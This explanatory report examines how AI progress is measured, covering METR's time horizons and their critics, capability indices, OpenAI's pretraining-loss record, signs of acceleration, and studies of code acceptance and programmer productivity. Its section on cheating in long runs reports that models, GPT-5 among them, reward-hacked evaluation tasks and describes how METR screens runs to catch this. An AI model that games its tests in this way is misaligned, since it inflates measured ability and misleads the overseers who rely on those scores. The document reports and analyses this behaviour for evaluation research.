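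Difficulty for models generally rose with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's true horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours would take a much larger one. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this flat stretch, predictions on held-out tasks improved on all 12 measures they used. The change also moved some horizons outside METR's original intervals, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o.

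This affects the estimates in minutes more than the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, and once rescaled, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time, which gives the wrong minutes for some early models but happens to track their ability well. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. *BRIDGE* (2026), a separate analysis of METR's tasks, also found a close fit, with human time accounting for 81% of the variation in difficulty.

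The same problem could also affect the longest tasks. Neither analysis covers tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones will follow the same line. If difficulty stops rising between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a slightly better model could appear to have a horizon five times as long. The newest horizons are therefore harder to interpret than those of 2025, because they depend on much longer tasks.

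### Unrealistic tasks

The most common complaint about METR's tasks is that they are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to treating the chart as a sign that models may soon replace a large share of office workers, because the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs have neither. METR largely agrees. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar objection by comparing projected horizons with the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google.

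In its defence, METR says it found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves were very different. The critic replied, in a discussion also published by Transformer, that the human times for many tasks in those fields were also guesses, that the tasks were no more realistic, and that AI companies were training their models intensively for all of them. Benchmarks that share these faults do not confirm one another, so the objection to comparing fields is fair. Human time is also a poorer guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found only a weak connection between time and success for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

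The complaint applies more to what people infer from the chart than to the chart itself. Tidy tasks cannot explain why 2026 models complete much longer tasks than 2024 models, since both were tested on the same kind of task. Training aimed at such tasks could explain part of the increase. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but they can train on similar ones.

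Other critics think the chart understates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post with a deliberately absurd title, argues that METR should not require the same success rate at every length, because people also fail more often on long tasks. If skilled engineers complete only 40% of the tasks of a certain length, a model that completes 45% has overtaken them, but its official 50% horizon is still shorter than those tasks. The post instead compares models' success rates with those of people. Its author concedes that the current horizons are sensitive to the quality of the human data. This is a particular problem for the post's method, which needs reliable human failure rates as well as completion times.

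### Cheating in long runs

Reward hacking could also inflate the horizons. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR now uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search every set of runs for suspicious behaviour. Several people then examine the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. Some of the tasks that METR removed or rewrote in January 2026 had been easy to pass by cheating.

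These checks probably catch most crude cheating, but they get harder as tasks get longer, because a run that lasts many hours leaves far more text to examine and gives the agent more chances to find a shortcut. Mistakes in checking long tasks also change the measured horizon more. Five RE-Bench problems can account for nearly five hours of a model's horizon, so a few undetected cheats on long tasks could have a similar effect. Strict checks could instead make the horizon too short, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Cheating is therefore a reason to trust the exact horizons of the newest models less than those of GPT-4o or o3, which depended on shorter tasks.

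### A forecast that lasted less than two months

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She predicted 24 hours instead because growth might have sped up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles of her forecast at about 15 and 40 hours.

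Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She did not trust the exact figure, given the wide interval, but found it hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured. That is close to what the recent trend implies. Starting from 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.6 months gives just under 100 hours by the end of December, while doubling every seven months gives about 35.

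METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is near the top of her January range and well short of 100 hours. It is only a rough test of either forecast, because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Predictions further ahead are much less certain. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four different curves fit METR's past results equally well but give very different predictions.

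Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning for much longer tasks. Debugging a failing test is work for one person, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that would take a person several years nearly always has to be split among a team. Carlini's agents divided the C compiler between them, and Cotra thinks agents already exceed 100 hours on jobs with such exact specifications. If most large projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of almost any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole could itself take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need, because adding people does not shorten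 the work that has to be done in order.

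## Has progress overall slowed down or sped up?

Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so they cannot show how fast models are improving overall. On broader measures, the leading models have improved faster since 2024 than before, and predictions of a plateau in 2025 or 2026 have failed. A further speedup in 2026 is less certain. Estimates of how much progress has sped up also depend on a scale on which one point may not always represent the same amount of improvement.

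### The case for a slowdown

For years, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and pretraining them on more text. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg also reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

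Many observers thought GPT-5, released in August 2025, confirmed that progress had slowed. In *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (The New Yorker, 2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport compared pretraining to building a car and the later stages of training to souping it up. He argued that developers had turned to the later stages because further pretraining no longer improved models enough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. He also told Newport that he heard few companies say the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones.

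The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps to explain this reception. Epoch AI gives these scores for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.3 | 117.9 to 130.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.2 | 131.4 to 139.3 |
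| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only three above o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. People who already used o3 had little reason to be impressed. The sceptics were also partly right about pretraining, since GPT-4.5 scored below o1, a reasoning model two months older.

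Other sceptics do not base their case on the pace of progress. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that language models stitch together plausible text without reference to meaning. A faster or slower rise in test scores would not settle whether they were right.

Naam compares forecasts with how models perform on real work. Extrapolating from the ECI, he calculated that the leading models of September 2026 should have an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks inside the company was about 12 minutes, and Google's was about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against the forecasts, but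 it doesn't show that progress has slowed down.

### Did reasoning hide a stall in pretraining?

At OpenAI, it did for almost three years. The evidence comes from pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

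In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which disclosed the company's record of its models' loss even though this helped competitors. He wanted developers to adopt loss as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI had tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. It reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

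*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. The sceptics of 2024 and 2025 were therefore largely right about OpenAI's pretraining, but they wrongly assumed that models could not improve much without progress in pretraining.

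The stall ended in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory.

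There are reasons not to extend the steep line far into the future. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, so the steep fall would presumably end when the backlog ran out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

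Mowshowitz raises another possible problem. OpenAI changed its tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens were longer, the newer models would have looked worse than they were. The early line would then be too flat and the sevenfold figure too high.

Neither the ECI nor the MCI, another capability index, shows a similar break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. On 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, a skill that pretraining loss does not measure but most benchmark scores depend on.

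Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point while presenting Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress loss misses in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best of these models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds at the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers uncertain, about half of recent progress has come from outside pretraining. A sevenfold faster fall in loss would then mean a much smaller speed-up in what models can do.

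### An S-curve that predicted a plateau

If pretraining could stall, reasoning might stall too. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's time horizons fit this pattern. They took the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ ÷ (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the other two numbers set the steepness and timing. The curve looks exponential at first, rises fastest at its turning point and then levels off. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

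This can be checked against later models, because the turning point of an S-curve is at exactly half its ceiling. GPT-5, released two months after the turning point, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling should be no higher than about 274 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, slightly above that limit.

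GPT-5's horizon was longer on METR's revised tasks, at 214 minutes, but twice that is only about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on those tasks in February 2026. The interval for that estimate started at 5.3 hours, so this result alone did not rule out the curve, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week does rule it out.

The curve had fitted the earlier data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. However, METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimise the error in minutes. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had no later data to test the curve on. The early part of an S-curve also looks much like an exponential, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from past data.

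Their second model is more interesting because it treats the base model and reasoning as separate technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this version, base models and reasoning follow separate S-curves, with fitted turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. It matched METR's seven-month doubling until about July 2026, when that trend implied a horizon of roughly seven hours, and then levelled off. Reasoning was near its turning point by then, so its contribution could at most double, which gives a ceiling of around 14 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is also well above that ceiling.

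Ge and colleagues did not intend to make a firm forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Both curves failed, but their general argument still holds. A long exponential can consist of several S-curves in a row, each driven by a new technique, and it ends if developers run out of new techniques. In 2026, pretraining began to improve again before reasoning levelled off.

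### How Epoch AI tested for a speed-up

The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks because no single one can compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-5. Easy tests are saturated, and every early model scores almost nothing on hard ones. Epoch AI links the tests through models that took more than one of them. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

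C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose α is 1 for two tests. On the older test, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y two units above X. On the newer test, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, which puts Z two units above Y. Z is therefore four units above X, even though X and Z have no test in common. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

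Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and results on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. It compared eight curves on each measure. The simplest was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five rose ever more steeply, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

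The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the scores of later models, then added one more result and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average prediction error over the following six months. This test is much stricter than the one Ge and colleagues used, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the researchers prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them.

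On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line since 2023. The two separate lines predicted best across these three, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving about two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. Several of the steeper curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, although the versions with two lines could have shown a slowdown if the later line had been flatter.

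Reasoning may not be the only cause of the speedup. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a smaller break in METR's time horizons to October. Either date could easily be wrong by several months because there are so few leading models.

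WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused recent reinforcement learning on this setting. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

Epoch AI warns that its finding may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these subjects, partly because the answers are easy to check automatically. Progress in writing, advice or management may not have sped up. But WeirdML V2 is also scored automatically, so automatic checking alone is not enough to speed up progress. Training models for similar work under similar conditions probably matters as much.

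### Inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Outsiders normally see only the models that companies release, but between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal benchmark results and training data and interviewed its staff. Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

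METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. It said the speed-up could be exaggerated because Anthropic might have tuned its models to the benchmarks and because Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow.

Unreleased models matter to this result because they don't fit the account that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old pace. A reader could reach that conclusion from the public models alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company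 wanted to avoid helping other developers, and METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

METR estimated that AI itself might account for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the point. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems had not yet carried out major training work on their own.

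Models improve through more training compute and better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI speeds up only the improvement of methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. She works at METR but did not see the redacted material.

Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because each further discovery is harder. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff guessed 12 times. Both numbers are rough, and METR gave the polls little weight, so their agreement is only weak support.

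Another possible explanation, which doesn't require AI to do the research, is that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) separated the ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that ran from 2024 into late 2026. The 2024 break appeared only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025, with a sudden doubling and then a steady rise, so each company sped up once.

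Anthropic's best score from Epoch AI rose from 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 12.5 points a year. The best reasoning models from all companies improved by about 14 points a year. Anthropic was therefore already close to the faster pace before its own break, so a further doubling of its pace would be more than a late arrival of the gains other companies had already made. But the early scores are too uncertain to rule out either explanation.

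In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

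In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, instead called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because AI can do more of the work while overall progress stays steady if the remaining problems are getting harder. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements.

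### No scale of capability has equal units

An increase from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as one from 20 °C to 30 °C. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that no measure of AI has this property, and that without it nobody can say whether capability itself is speeding up. An invented example shows why. Six models appear a year apart, and researchers measure each of them in three ways:

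| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Score on a hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 102 | 20 minutes | 12% |
| 3 | 103 | 40 minutes | 27% |
| 4 | 104 | 80 minutes | 50% |
| 5 | 105 | 160 minutes | 73% |
| 6 | 106 | 320 minutes | 88% |

On the index, progress is perfectly steady. Measured in minutes, it speeds up, and the last year adds more than all the earlier improvements combined. On the test, yearly gains rise from 7 points to 23 and then fall to 15, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down. All three columns describe the same models, and each is a simple mathematical transformation of the others.

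The same problem arises with the real figures Lewis uses, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this absurd result, but Nguyen and Fithian showed that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either.

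The ECI's units depend on the S-shaped function that Epoch AI assumes. Under that function, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark always counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other functions can fit the scores just as well but would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad trend.

He is more concerned that researchers design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. In 2024, when reasoning models arrived, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning. These tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so the index may have tilted towards what reasoning models do best.

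METR's tasks could have produced a similar bend. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps that take a person seconds or minutes, while most of the others need many steps in a row. A small gain in the reliability of each step produces a large gain on long tasks. Once the leading models could do the short tasks, further gains had to come from the long ones, so their scores would have begun to rise faster even if the models were improving steadily. Lewis notes that WeirdML V2, the one measure without a speed-up, is a single test that separates models less sharply. Epoch AI's three findings of a speed-up may therefore share a flaw, in which case they don't confirm one another.

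Money has equal units, and Lewis suggests that it may be the least bad measure of progress. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as capability.

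A total's growth rate can also rise when the growth rates of its parts stay the same. If one company starts with $90 million in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $10 million and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd's figures partly reflect this effect, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

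### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale of the ECI can change the distances between models, but not their order. GPT-5.2 is still more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is also still weaker than the older o1, so it is safe to say that reasoning training achieved something that a larger pretraining run had not.

A growth rate describes only the measure it was calculated from. METR's doubling times describe the length of certain software tasks, and OpenAI's loss record describes how well its models predict certain code. METR's figure of 1.9 describes points on Anthropic's index. If a point near the top of that index represents less improvement than one lower down, the true speed-up is smaller, and the confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty. Claims of a slowdown have the same weakness. For example, the three-point difference between o3 and GPT-5 does not prove that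 the improvement was small.

A sudden bend in the trend is harder to attribute to the scale than a gradual curve, because rescaling can easily curve a straight line but can create a sudden bend only if the scale changes abruptly at that score. OpenAI's models began to improve faster from a score of about 128. Anthropic's passed through the same range in 2024 without a similar break, so a fault at one point on the scale cannot be the whole explanation. A scale that favours reasoning models could still explain the whole difference, because Anthropic did not release one until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Researchers could test this by recalculating the trend using only benchmarks that existed before 2024, but the best models already score near the maximum on many of them.

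## Do developers accept the code, and does it save them time?

Higher scores matter to programmers only if the code is good enough to keep and getting it from AI takes less time than writing it themselves. For much of 2025, the evidence on both points was discouraging. The maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. Measurements from late 2025 onwards are more favourable, but they are less certain, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

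### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A programmer submits a change to an open-source project as a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers merges it (adds it to the project), rejects it or asks for revisions. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults. The changes were to scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool), and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The main analysis used the 265 changes that had passed the hidden tests and counted every change that had failed them as rejected.

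METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from a model. It asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models, but it could not give the maintainers the automatic checks they normally rely on.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether code is good, so METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes to review that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it.

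The 68% is imprecise because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so the model's score in that example could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The comparison also favors the human programmers, because they had usually revised their changes after feedback, while each model had one attempt. METR thinks that better instructions or a round of comments might fix many of the problems in the models' changes.

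METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Released | Changes that passed the tests | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
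| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough, because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and their time estimates come in wide bands. METR is confident that the tests overstate ability, but not that they overstate the rate of improvement. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not led the benchmark on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

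### What reviewers check

Tests check what a program does with a chosen set of inputs. A reviewer also checks whether the change follows the project's style, touches only what it needs to and will be easy to maintain. Suppose an agent fixes the shop's page counter on the search page, but the order history has its own copy of the same faulty formula. Even if every test passes, a maintainer would probably ask the agent to write one shared function for both pages and undo any unrelated tidying.

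METR's maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not properly fix the bug, broke something else, or were poorly written. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Opus 4's failures were only in code quality, whereas the older model had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 but wrote noticeably worse code. Counting merges hides much of this, because a change that needs a few better variable names counts the same as one that does not work.

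Some of the rejected changes needed more than minor fixes. When METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

Training may widen the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested that models trained with automatic rewards might do better on work that a program can score than on work it cannot, such as writing clear documentation. But some of the difference in pace would appear even if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing changes. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks that passed the tests rose from about 32% to 66%, a gain of 34 points. If maintainers had accepted half of the passing changes throughout, acceptance would have risen from 16% to 33%, a gain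 of 17 points, although both rates would have roughly doubled.

Reviewers also trust code less when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed programmers on how willing they were to accept changes without asking for an explanation, if the changes had passed automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, 146 people were less willing to accept AI changes than human ones and 21 were more willing. Experienced reviewers were no less distrustful than others. This distrust cannot easily explain METR's result, because the maintainers in that study would have had to guess which changes a model had written.

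Acceptance rates in everyday use can look much better. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests it studied. In everyday use, people choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask for revisions, and METR's study allowed for neither. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeeded when the agents responded to specific comments and moved towards what the reviewers wanted.

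Maintainers also merge code that does not do what it is meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown whether the change made the program faster. Merge rates can therefore understate a model's ability in some settings and overstate it in others.

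### Has the share of acceptable code stopped rising?

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a March 2026 Entropic Thoughts blog post widely discussed on the forum Hacker News, uses METR's data to make the best statistical argument that models have stagnated. It looks only at how often maintainers would merge the models' changes, and suggests that this rate rose in a single step around the end of 2024 and then stayed flat, rather than rising steadily.

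The author checked this with leave-one-out cross-validation, which means hiding one model's result, fitting a curve to the others, predicting the hidden result and repeating this for each model. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions, so a lower score is better. Its square root gives a typical error in percentage points:

| Assumption about the merge rate | Brier score | Typical error |
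|---|---|---|
| It rises steadily | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| It jumps once and then stays level | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| It never changes | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The flat line predicted best, and the author concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

Five models are far too few to support this. The best and worst predictions differ by less than a point and a half, and the test puts a rising line at a particular disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, so when its result is hidden, the line has to be extended back eight months from four results that span only seven months. The merge rates are also uncertain. If maintainers accept 30% of a model's changes on 95 tasks, the margin of error from chance alone is about nine points either way, so a true difference of ten points between two models could easily go unnoticed.

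The flat line also did better than the step, so the same test would rule out the late-2024 improvement that the author thought likely. METR described the rise in acceptance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as large. A test that fails to detect that rise is too weak to show that nothing improved afterwards.

The chart also depends on which models were included. GPT-5 is the only one from OpenAI, and its poor code quality lowers the later part of the chart. This is evidence about GPT-5, but it is weak evidence of whether each company's models are improving. Under maintainer review, the time horizons of Anthropic's four models rose unevenly, from 2 minutes to 6, 4 and then 8.

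The data also end too early. The supposedly flat stretch lasts seven months, from February to September 2025, rather than more than a year, and it stops just before the release of the models that many programmers describe as a turning point. The author acknowledged in a postscript that newer models might be better, but noted that people had said the same throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5.

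FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June 2026, partly fills this gap. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote its criteria for code they would merge. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led on the hardest tasks with 13.4%. That is low, but a single score cannot show a trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored much higher than Fable 5.1 on the later FrontierCode 2.0. If that version still measures what maintainers would merge, this suggests that acceptable code was becoming more common in late 2026.

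### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Whether code needed corrections or was accepted by a maintainer doesn't show whether AI saved time in producing it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested time savings directly for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code.

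Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned each of the 246 jobs at random, as if by tossing a coin, to allow or forbid AI. Where it was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on revisions after review. The measure was:

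change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

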